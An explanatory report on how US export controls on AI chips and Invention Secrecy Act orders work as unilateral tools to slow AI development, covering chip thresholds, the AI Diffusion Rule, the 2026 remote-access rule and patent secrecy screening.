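# Export controls on AI chips and invention secrecy orders as unilateral ways to govern AI development

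## Two legal powers and the parts of AI development they reach

Export controls and invention secrecy orders let the United States government restrict a technology without signing a treaty. An export control requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology may go to certain places, people or uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls broadly to the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, mainly to keep those chips from China. A secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 stops the patent office from publishing a patent application or granting the patent, and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention.

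The US government can use both powers unilaterally, without the agreement of the country or inventor it restrains. Chip controls keep a rival country from buying chips it wants, whereas a secrecy order binds people under US law and affects a rival only by keeping it from learning about the invention.

### What AI development needs

Developers train an AI model by running a learning algorithm over a very large body of data on thousands of chips at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names three inputs to progress at the frontier: compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the amount of computation available for training or running models. All three inputs depend on skilled people and electricity. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of somewhere between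 two and six each year.

Chips are the easiest of these for one state to restrict. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons. Training runs need physical infrastructure that draws a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can deny access to chips through licensing, and regulators can count arithmetic operations. Chips and computing time also account for 54 to 62 percent of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

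Algorithms are harder to control because they are information, and no government can recall information after it is published. A secrecy order therefore has to come before publication, when an algorithm may be known to a few people in one country and that country's law can forbid them to pass it on.

A single state has less control over people and energy. It can refuse visas, and Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021), in *AI Policy Levers*, thought refusals might be particularly effective against the transfer of tacit knowledge, which people learn through long practice rather than from textbooks. But engineers also move between other countries (China attracted more than 3,000 chip engineers from Taiwan), and US companies rely heavily on foreign staff. AI also needs a lot of electricity, but no foreign government can ration the power that a large country generates for itself. A single AI chip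 draws about 1,000 watts, and by late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a power capacity comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

### The chip supply chain

Designing the most advanced AI chips takes a year or longer, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, and designers such as Nvidia and AMD employ tens of thousands of people. The finished design is a set of files that describe the chip's physical layout. A factory then builds that layout on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon about 30 centimetres across.

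Most of the leading AI chip designers are American. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia alone accounted for over 66 percent of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. TSMC, whose plants are mostly in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading AI chips. It joins each processor to high-bandwidth memory, a specialised fast memory made mostly by Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Factories need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest features, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds them.

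Japan's role is less well known. In *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, Lin uses market data from around 2021 to show that two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, supplied 96 percent of the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive material. In the same data, American firms held 96 percent of the market for chip design software and most of the market for several kinds of tools that lay thin films on wafers. Lin cautions that a lead in design may be harder to turn into lasting control, because software and intellectual property are easier to transfer than machines.

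These positions let the United States control chips it does not make. Its share of world fabrication capacity fell from around 37 percent in 1990 to about 10 percent in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*, but US rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American software and equipment.

The United States needs allies to control exports of chipmaking machines that American firms do not make. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), it began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep EUV machines from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. China would have received its first machine in 2019 if the Dutch had not blocked the sale. Japan and the Netherlands adopted controls similar to the American ones soon after October 2022, but the controls did not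 fully match. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a congressional report on chipmaking equipment, found that China got no EUV machines but kept buying vast quantities of other highly capable tools. Taipei Times (2025), citing the committee's findings, reported that ASML and Tokyo Electron substantially increased their sales to restricted Chinese firms as Washington tightened the rules for American toolmakers. The chip controls are therefore unilateral in legal form, but their effect depends partly on Dutch and Japanese decisions.

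### The patent bargain and its suspension

The US Supreme Court's *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023) describes a patent as a bargain between an inventor and the public. The inventor discloses a new design or technology for everyone's benefit and receives, for a limited term, protection from competitors who would exploit it. The opinion starts from the clause of the Constitution that lets Congress grant inventors exclusive rights for limited times to promote science and the useful arts (Fed Circuit Blog, 2023).

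The disclosure must let a skilled person in the field make and use the invention. Amgen, a drug company, lost its case because it had claimed potentially millions more antibodies than it had taught anyone to make. This requirement makes a patent application sensitive because the application must contain working instructions. For this reason, a former head of the patent office, whom Fischer and colleagues cite, described patents as unique "how to" information.

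A secrecy order suspends both the public disclosure and the monopoly that come with a patent, even though the inventor has already described the invention to the government. If the head of an interested government agency concludes that publication might be "detrimental to the national security", the statute, published on GovInfo, requires the Commissioner of Patents to order the invention kept secret and withhold both publication and the patent. Many orders also bar the inventor from selling or licensing the technology to anyone but the government. The power covers entirely privately funded inventions as well as those in which the government has a stake.

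However, a secrecy order reaches only inventions that somebody files in a patent application. It cannot suppress a method that an AI researcher posts online before applying for a patent, or one that a company keeps as a trade secret and never files. Fischer and colleagues thought the power was better suited to chips, because private industry does most chip research and largely does not publish it. Chip companies do file many patents. Intel and Qualcomm were both among the twelve largest recipients of US patents in 2019.

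### Three aims

People who favour such measures want different things from them, and a measure that serves one aim may do little for another.

The declared purpose of the chip controls is to slow a rival. AI Frontiers describes the goal as holding back China's chip industry and keeping the American lead in computing power. This aim is relative, so a government can achieve it while the rival continues to improve. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chip controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI further. That may well be right, but the controls could still have delayed China by a year.

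A government may instead want to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading, regardless of who leads in AI development. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that if training keeps getting cheaper, novices will be able to train models that can help them make a biological weapon soon after the best models gain that ability. Preventing this depends on limiting how many people can reproduce a result. Keeping a method secret affects that number directly, whereas a chip rule aimed at one country does so only in part.

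Some people want to slow all AI developers so that safety research or regulation can catch up. Neither power suits that purpose well. Most of the large AI companies want more chips than they can get, so a chip denied to a Chinese buyer will probably go to somebody else. A secrecy order comes closer because it also keeps a method from the inventor's domestic competitors, but each order covers only one invention. Fischer and colleagues sorted the US government's tools under six goals, which included weakening a rival's AI industry and strengthening the domestic one, but not a general slowdown. For a government that only wants to stay ahead, slowing its own researchers is a drawback of secrecy.

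### How the two powers combine

Researchers often measure a developer's position by its effective compute, which is its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Chip controls reduce a follower's compute, while secrecy reduces its algorithmic efficiency by keeping the leader's methods from it. Halving either one halves the follower's effective compute.

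A short formula turns a gap in effective compute into a delay. Suppose the leader has effective compute *E* today, the follower has *E/k*, and both amounts grow by a factor *g* every year. After *T* years the follower has *E* × *g*^*T* / *k*. It reaches the leader's present level when *g*^*T* = *k*, which gives

*T* = ln *k* / ln *g*.

In an example with invented numbers, chip controls leave the follower with a fifth of the leader's effective compute (*k* = 5), and both sides' effective compute grows fourfold a year (*g* = 4). The delay is about 1.2 years. If secrecy also halves the follower's efficiency, *k* rises to 10 and the delay to about 1.7 years. At this growth rate, each halving adds exactly six months, however large the gap already is. Because the delay depends on the logarithm of *k*, doubling it requires squaring *k*, here from 5 to 25.

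The answer is sensitive to *g*, and four is a low value. It is close to the growth of compute alone, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives as 4.1-fold a year for notable models. Effective compute grows faster because efficiency also improves. Three estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* put that improvement at roughly three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes gains from better data, is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

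| Yearly growth of effective compute | Delay if *k* = 5 | Delay if *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 14 months | 20 months |
| 15× (compute 5×, efficiency 3×) | 7 months | 10 months |
| 50× (compute 5×, efficiency 10×) | 5 months | 7 months |

In a fast-moving field the same gap thus amounts to fewer months, although more happens in each of them.

The formula leaves out several things that would shorten the delay, including smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute. A calculation that counted only the other two thirds would overstate *k* by half and, at *g* = 4, the delay by about three and a half months. The formula also leaves out substitutes, such as chips that Huawei makes through its own supply chain and US cloud services that Chinese firms use illegally.

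Copying may matter more than either. Followers can read published methods or train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation). In one early case, the copy kept 97 percent of the original's capabilities using about 3 percent of the training compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls about sixtyfold a year. At that rate, a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute would reach the leader's present level in about five months without buying more chips.

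Other omissions work in the opposite direction. The formula treats compute and efficiency as independent, yet some of the best algorithms help mainly at large scale. In experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. A follower short of chips would then gain less from the same algorithm, so chip controls would reduce both its compute and its efficiency. The evidence is thin because the experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude below the scale to which the paper extrapolates.

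The formula also ignores what developers gain from using their models. Serving a model to millions of customers also takes chips, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after releasing R1 in 2025, presumably because it had too few chips. A follower's model can match the leader's on tests and still earn the follower less money or help less with its research.

### Both powers before the 2022 chip rules

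Neither power was a new idea when the chip rules arrived. In March 2021 Fischer and colleagues ranked ten tools by how likely the US government was to use them on AI for national security purposes. Export controls came third, after research funding and limits on foreign investment. Fischer and colleagues judged that the government was already using export controls and was likely to use them further. At that time, the United States only minimally restricted graphics processors, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.

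Fischer and colleagues ranked secrecy orders sixth. They saw some chance that the government had already issued a few for AI inventions, which outsiders could not know, but considered extensive use "highly unlikely" outside a national security crisis. They had doubts about secrecy orders because the power was narrow and because AI researchers in 2021 published quickly and openly. They expected the government to use the orders more often if it came to see AI as a greater security concern. The most drastic form of secrecy, a law that would classify a whole field of AI research from the moment anyone produced it, as US law does for nuclear weapons, ranked last.

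## How US export controls on AI chips work

The United States controls chip exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the act for civilian goods and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS sets out its rules in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and amends them by publishing new rules in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. ECRA exempts BIS from the duty most agencies have to consult the public before changing a regulation, as BIS noted in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS has changed the chip controls every year since 2022, often through an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately and is opened to public comment afterwards.

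### From a listed item to a licence decision

An exporter starts by classifying the item against the Bureau of Industry and Security's list of controlled goods, software and technology. Entry 3A090 covers advanced computing chips, such as Nvidia's H100. Entry 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain those chips, such as a server with eight H100s, so a seller cannot avoid the control by installing the chips in a machine first.

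The licence requirement also depends on the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the chip rules mainly restrict exports to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. China is in this group, the EAR count Hong Kong as part of China, and the chip rules treat Macau in the same way. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply chips anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

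An exporter may also need a licence because of who the buyer is. The Entity List names foreign companies and institutions that may not receive specified items without a licence, even if other buyers in the same country may. In October 2023 BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. After that, a factory anywhere in the world needed a licence to make chips for them with US technology. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. Six weeks later, during a trade truce with China, a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended this change until 9 November 2026.

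Some uses, such as building a supercomputer or making advanced chips in China, require a licence whoever the buyer is. These end-use controls apply when the exporter has "knowledge" of the use. The EAR define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that the use will occur, so an exporter who ignores obvious warning signs can still break the rule.

Goods that require a licence can still be exported if BIS approves. The exporter applies to BIS, which consults other departments and decides under the review policy that the EAR set for that kind of transaction. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant shows an exceptional reason to approve, while under case-by-case review it has no default answer. In January 2026, the government made it possible for Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China by changing only the review policy and leaving the licence requirement in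 place.

Under ECRA, each wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Without proving intent, BIS can also impose civil fines of $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. For a large company, the heaviest sanction may be a denial order, which cuts it off from US exports altogether.

### Total processing performance

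BIS needs a number that separates AI chips from ordinary ones, and the main one it uses is total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it through the multiply-accumulate, the step of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, which makes up most of the work in a neural network:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bit length of the numbers).

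The factor of two is there because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. Chipmakers usually publish the doubled figure already, so TPP is simply their figure for trillions of operations per second times the bit length. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The strictest control starts at a score of 4,800, and the H100 scores more than three times that. Multiplying by bit length stops a designer from lowering the score by quoting the chip's speed in a different number format. The H100 performs about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but each counts for half as much, so the score stays the same. BIS uses the chip's ordinary speed, not the doubled speed Nvidia advertises for data in which half the numbers are zeros.

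| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | about 2,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

TPP measures only a chip's peak arithmetic speed. It leaves out how fast the chip reads from memory and exchanges data with other chips, although both affect how well it runs a large model. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 reads its memory over 40 percent faster. Several later rules address these omissions.

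### Foreign-made chips and the machines that make them

The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to some goods that never enter the United States, such as a chip that TSMC ships from Taiwan to China. It covers a product made abroad if the product is the direct product of specified US software or technology, or if the factory that made it or a major component of that factory is. The product must also be of a listed kind and, in most versions of the rule, go to a listed destination or company. Practically every factory that can make an advanced chip meets the technology test, because the United States leads in design software and chipmaking tools.

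The rule also covers chips that no American company designed. If a Chinese firm sends TSMC its own design for a chip above the thresholds, the finished chip is a direct product of US tools, so TSMC needs a licence to deliver it. China's own factories use American tools too, but US officials are not in a position to stop a factory in Shanghai from delivering chips to its customer. The United States therefore restricts the factories' access to chipmaking machines, to limit what they can make.

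The October 2022 rules required a licence for certain chipmaking tools, and for almost any US item sent to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. For processors, "advanced" meant roughly the 16-nanometre generation or newer, and BIS set separate limits for memory chips. BIS also restricted American citizens and residents from helping these factories, which led toolmakers to withdraw engineers who serviced machines already installed.

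These measures did not by themselves stop Dutch and Japanese firms from selling machines that contained little American technology, and their governments' controls did not fully match the American ones. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS exempted Japan, the Netherlands and a number of other partners from the rule that covered equipment for China in general. It could have claimed authority over many of their machines but left the decision to the allied governments. This preserved their cooperation but left the differences between the national lists unresolved.

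### The thresholds of 2022 and 2023

Under the October 2022 chip control, a chip needed a licence for China if it reached 4,800 on a measure equivalent to TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. BIS chose the second condition because the chips in a large training run constantly pass results to each other. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, at 4,992 and exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

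Nvidia responded to the export controls by making versions of its chips for China with a slower connection between chips. The A800 had the full arithmetic speed of the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was a similar version of the H100. Both were legal to sell, and a Chinese developer could partly make up for the slower connection with careful programming.

BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection speed from the definition. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, which caught the A800 and the H800. A threshold on TPP alone would have left an easy way round it, however, because a customer could buy many chips that each fell just below 4,800 and join them together. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's advanced silicon. Entry 3A090.a,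 the stricter part of the control, covers a chip that has either

- a TPP of at least 4,800, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

Performance density measures how advanced a chip is, regardless of its size. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824 and an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. If a manufacturer split the design into five equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,165, well below 4,800. But each would also have a fifth of the area, so its density would still be 19.4 and it would still need a licence. To avoid the licence requirement, the manufacturer would have to split the H100 into ten chips with a TPP of about 1,582 each, and a customer would then have to connect ten times as many chips.

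A second part of the entry, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker data-centre chips that fall short of the stricter category. It applies to chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to fall outside both groups. Its TPP of 2,368 was just under 2,400, and its density was about 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold, because it used a full-sized piece of silicon to deliver a fraction of the H100's speed.

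In the 2023 revision, BIS extended the licence requirement beyond China to some forty other countries that it considered likely routes for diversion or that were already subject to tighter controls. It also introduced the headquarters test, to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the requirement by having chips delivered to subsidiaries in third countries.

### Memory, foundries and a worldwide licence

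By late 2024 China was producing its own AI processors, and BIS turned to high-bandwidth memory, a component that Chinese firms could not yet make well. The December 2024 rule added it to the list as entry 3A090.c. The entry covers memory with a bandwidth above two gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which included all the high-bandwidth memory in production at the time. BIS also applied a foreign direct product rule, which extended the control to memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. Chinese buyers could still get the memory if it was already joined to a processor that was legal to sell.

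Another problem was that a foundry such as TSMC, which makes chips to other companies' designs, cannot always tell who will use them. In late 2024 a processor from Huawei, which was on the Entity List, turned out to contain silicon that TSMC had made for another customer. In response, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and the companies that package chips to presume that an advanced processor belongs under 3A090.a unless they can show otherwise. A later rule in the Federal Register (2026) lists three ways to overcome the presumption: the designer has BIS approval, an approved company packages the chip, or the designer meets set criteria for temporary authorisation.

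In the same week of January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published its most ambitious measure, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule. Until then, exporters needed licences only for certain countries and companies, and smugglers could route chips through any unlisted country. The Diffusion Rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country and used exceptions and quotas to sort countries into three tiers.

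The United States and a short list of allies were in the top tier and could buy chips with few limits. The allies included Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, according to a summary on JD Supra, a site that republishes law firms' notes. For certain transactions, the buyer had to certify that the chips would not leave this group of countries and that it would not rent them to outsiders through the cloud. BIS had to receive the certificate before export if the total TPP of the chips in a shipment exceeded 253 million, equal to about 16,000 H100s. China and the other D:5 countries stayed in the bottom tier, under a presumption of denial. Most countries were in the middle tier. Each had a national quota of about 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, which approved data-centre companies could exceed.

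The Diffusion Rule was also the first rule to control AI models themselves. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model without repeating the training. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of models trained using more than 10^26 operations, with an exemption for models whose weights were published. BIS created entry 4E091 for the controlled weights.

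None of this took practical effect. Technology companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025, just before most of the requirements were due to begin, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The text nevertheless stayed in the EAR for another eighteen months, which caused trouble over the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

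In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The letter also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or connection speed, which the 2023 thresholds did not measure. When a language model generates text, the chip has to reread the model's weights from memory for each small piece of output, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 reads its memory at 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the H100, although its total processing performance (TPP) is less than a sixth of the H100's.

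The ban lasted three months. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences for the H20, and in August the company agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. The government was able to reverse its policy twice without changing the list of controlled items or its thresholds, because BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter and can decide applications as it likes.

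A larger change came on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, and AMD the comparable MI325X, to China in exchange for 25 percent of the proceeds (Pillsbury, 2026). The rule that put this into effect on 15 January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000, narrowly qualifies, while Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits. The TPP limit for case-by-case review is more than four times the 4,800 at which the licence requirement begins. The H200 has almost seven times the TPP of the H20.

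An applicant has to meet several conditions. The chip must already be on sale in the United States. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American customers. The customer in China must have procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. The application must list any remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or who have a parent company there. Total shipments of a chip model to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped for use in the United States.

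This volume cap may not limit sales very tightly. It appears to count all past American shipments, so it does not shrink as American data centres replace their H200s with newer chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese firms could buy just under a million H200s under the policy. That was more than twice the number of comparable chips that China's factories were expected to make that year. BIS forecast only about 100 additional licence applications a year, but one application can cover many thousands of chips.

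The friendlier review applies only to exports from the United States, and a direct shipment from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment on US soil to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter claims. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the government raised its tariff on semiconductors at the same time, using the same performance limits. Tang and Tran conclude that BIS required the chips to pass through the United States so that the 25 percent tariff would apply. The testing has some value as a check on disguised chips, but a laboratory in Taiwan could have done it. Whether the government may lawfully charge for exports in this way is a separate question.

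China has since limited its own companies' purchases, so an American licence does not guarantee a sale. As a side effect of the January rule, H200 exports to a Chinese company in Beijing qualified for case-by-case review, while exports of the same chip to its subsidiary in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial.

### Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies

The Diffusion Rule replaced the narrower 2023 licence requirements in the text of the EAR with a worldwide requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement in May 2025, it was unclear for some months whether the headquarters test still applied, and therefore whether the Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence.

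On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that exporters still need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a parent in Macau or in a D:5 country such as China, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) says the requirement has been in force since November 2023.

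Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), relaying reporting by Bloomberg, described the guidance as closing a gap through which Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, without licences. Administration officials disputed that the gap had ever existed. Their position makes legal sense, because guidance can interpret a rule but cannot create a new duty. Still, a seller who believed that the licence requirement had lapsed might have shipped chips without one.

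Until further notice, BIS allowed genuine data-centre operators that otherwise followed the EAR to keep using and servicing chips already delivered to them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. The guidance did not address Chinese companies that rented chips abroad but owned none there.

### Remote access and the rule of November 2026

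Renting chips remotely had long been outside the controls. BIS concluded in January 2009 that a company providing computing power over a network does not export anything, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer receives only the results of the computation, while the chip stays where it is. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on thousands of chips in Malaysia that it could not have bought.

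*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The official text uses "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence throughout, as a presidential order requires.

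The rule does not declare cloud computing an export. It attaches the restriction to the chip instead. An exporter needs a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go to a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. In H100s that is

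12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 760,

and in B200s about 330. BIS reviews applications case by case.

A cluster of this size is small compared with those of the largest developers. If 760 H100s ran at 40 percent of their peak speed, a common rule of thumb for training, they would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. They would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the point at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model. BIS has therefore set the threshold far below the computing power needed for a frontier training run, so the licence requirement will also affect Chinese firms that want to run existing models for customers or train modest ones.

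A low threshold can catch developers who split a sensitive workload across clusters. Nine months before the rule, Tang and Tran reported that several experts thought a developer might use about ten clusters, so a regulator would have to set the threshold at a tenth of the size of the run it wanted to catch. The November rule also adds together "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. A Chinese firm that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers would seem to stay under the limit at every one. But training a single model across them would be slow, and if a network were fast enough to help, the data centers might count as linked.

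Several provisions keep a data centre from escaping through timing or assembly:

- If a data centre begins to serve Chinese companies above the threshold after it has received its chips, whoever controls the chips needs a licence for the change of use.
- A data centre that already served such companies before the rule appeared has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If it continues without one, it may "face future export restrictions".
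- A foreign manufacturer cannot avoid the rule by building US chips into a larger product. The EAR normally leave foreign-made goods alone if they contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but this exemption does not apply here.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. Chinese internet companies run very large recommender systems abroad, so the exemption leaves much ordinary business unaffected. It also means that data centre operators have to know what their chips are being used for, because the same chips that rank videos during the day can train a language model at night.

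The control appears not to cover data centres inside the United States. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and an American company that buys a chip and installs it in Virginia does none of these. Tang and Tran's experts saw this as the harder legal case. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives had passed by early 2026, would amend ECRA to extend export-control authority to cloud services directly. Without such a law, the government has more control over a Chinese customer's access to chips in Malaysia than in Virginia.

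The November rule also makes it harder to move the chips themselves through third countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in the five countries without this licence if BIS receives monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one, but the remote-access control still applies if it rents the chips to Chinese customers above the threshold.

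BIS also warned that countries whose governments tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the export control system, and that the people and companies involved could be added to the Entity List. It gave foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome the January 2025 presumption when a chip's designer is in a country subject to licence requirements. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer to order chips from TSMC by setting up an office in Singapore.

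Finally, the rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It removed the worldwide licence requirement from the EAR and restored the older country-based requirements. It also removed entry 4E091, so the control list no longer has an entry for model weights. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. That rule brings a foreign-made chip under the EAR even if it is going to a country for which no licence is necessary. BIS therefore keeps its authority over the chip if the buyer later resells it or starts renting it to a Chinese company.

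Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the main disputes to include the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres. The firm also says some of BIS's statements in the rule are open to challenge, because they assert the legal status of deals that data-centre operators made with Chinese customers before the new control existed.

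## How an invention secrecy order works

Sections 181 to 188 of title 35 of the U.S. Code, a short chapter titled *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, set the rules for secrecy orders. Suppose a private AI laboratory in California, with no government money, finds a way to train models with half the usual compute and applies for a patent.

### From 1917 to the permanent act

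Congress first let the patent office keep inventions secret in 1917, but only for the duration of the First World War. It restored the power in July 1940, at first for two years, then extended it until the end of the Second World War. The office lifted most of its wartime orders in 1945 but kept issuing new ones, and by 1951 roughly 2,400 were in force. Nestor explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, a 2026 law review article, that the coming peace treaty with Japan would have ended these orders automatically and opened the applications to the public. The Invention Secrecy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 February 1952, made the wartime power permanent, on the reasoning that people also invent weapons in peacetime.

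### Screening and referral

The laboratory's application goes first to a small group at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) that checks applications for security risks. In a 2025 court filing, the examiners' union said that 25 of the office's nearly 9,000 examiners do this work as a side duty and spend little more than two minutes on each application, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). Squires (2026), the office's director, put the number of new applications in fiscal 2025 at about 475,000. At two minutes each, that comes to about 630 hours a year for each of the 25. The union had a reason to understate the screening, because it was arguing that the office does little national security work. Its estimate of about 50 secrecy orders a year is lower than most recent official counts.

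The screeners use the Patent Security Category Review List, which defence agencies supply. The current list is classified, and the last edition publicly available in full dates from January 1971. Nestor found entries in it for chemical warfare agents, solar photovoltaic generators, inflatable boats and noise devices for psychological warfare. The government released a 2009 edition with nearly all of it blacked out. The headings still visible are almost the same as in 1971 and include "Computers", but an applicant cannot tell whether that heading covers a method of training AI models.

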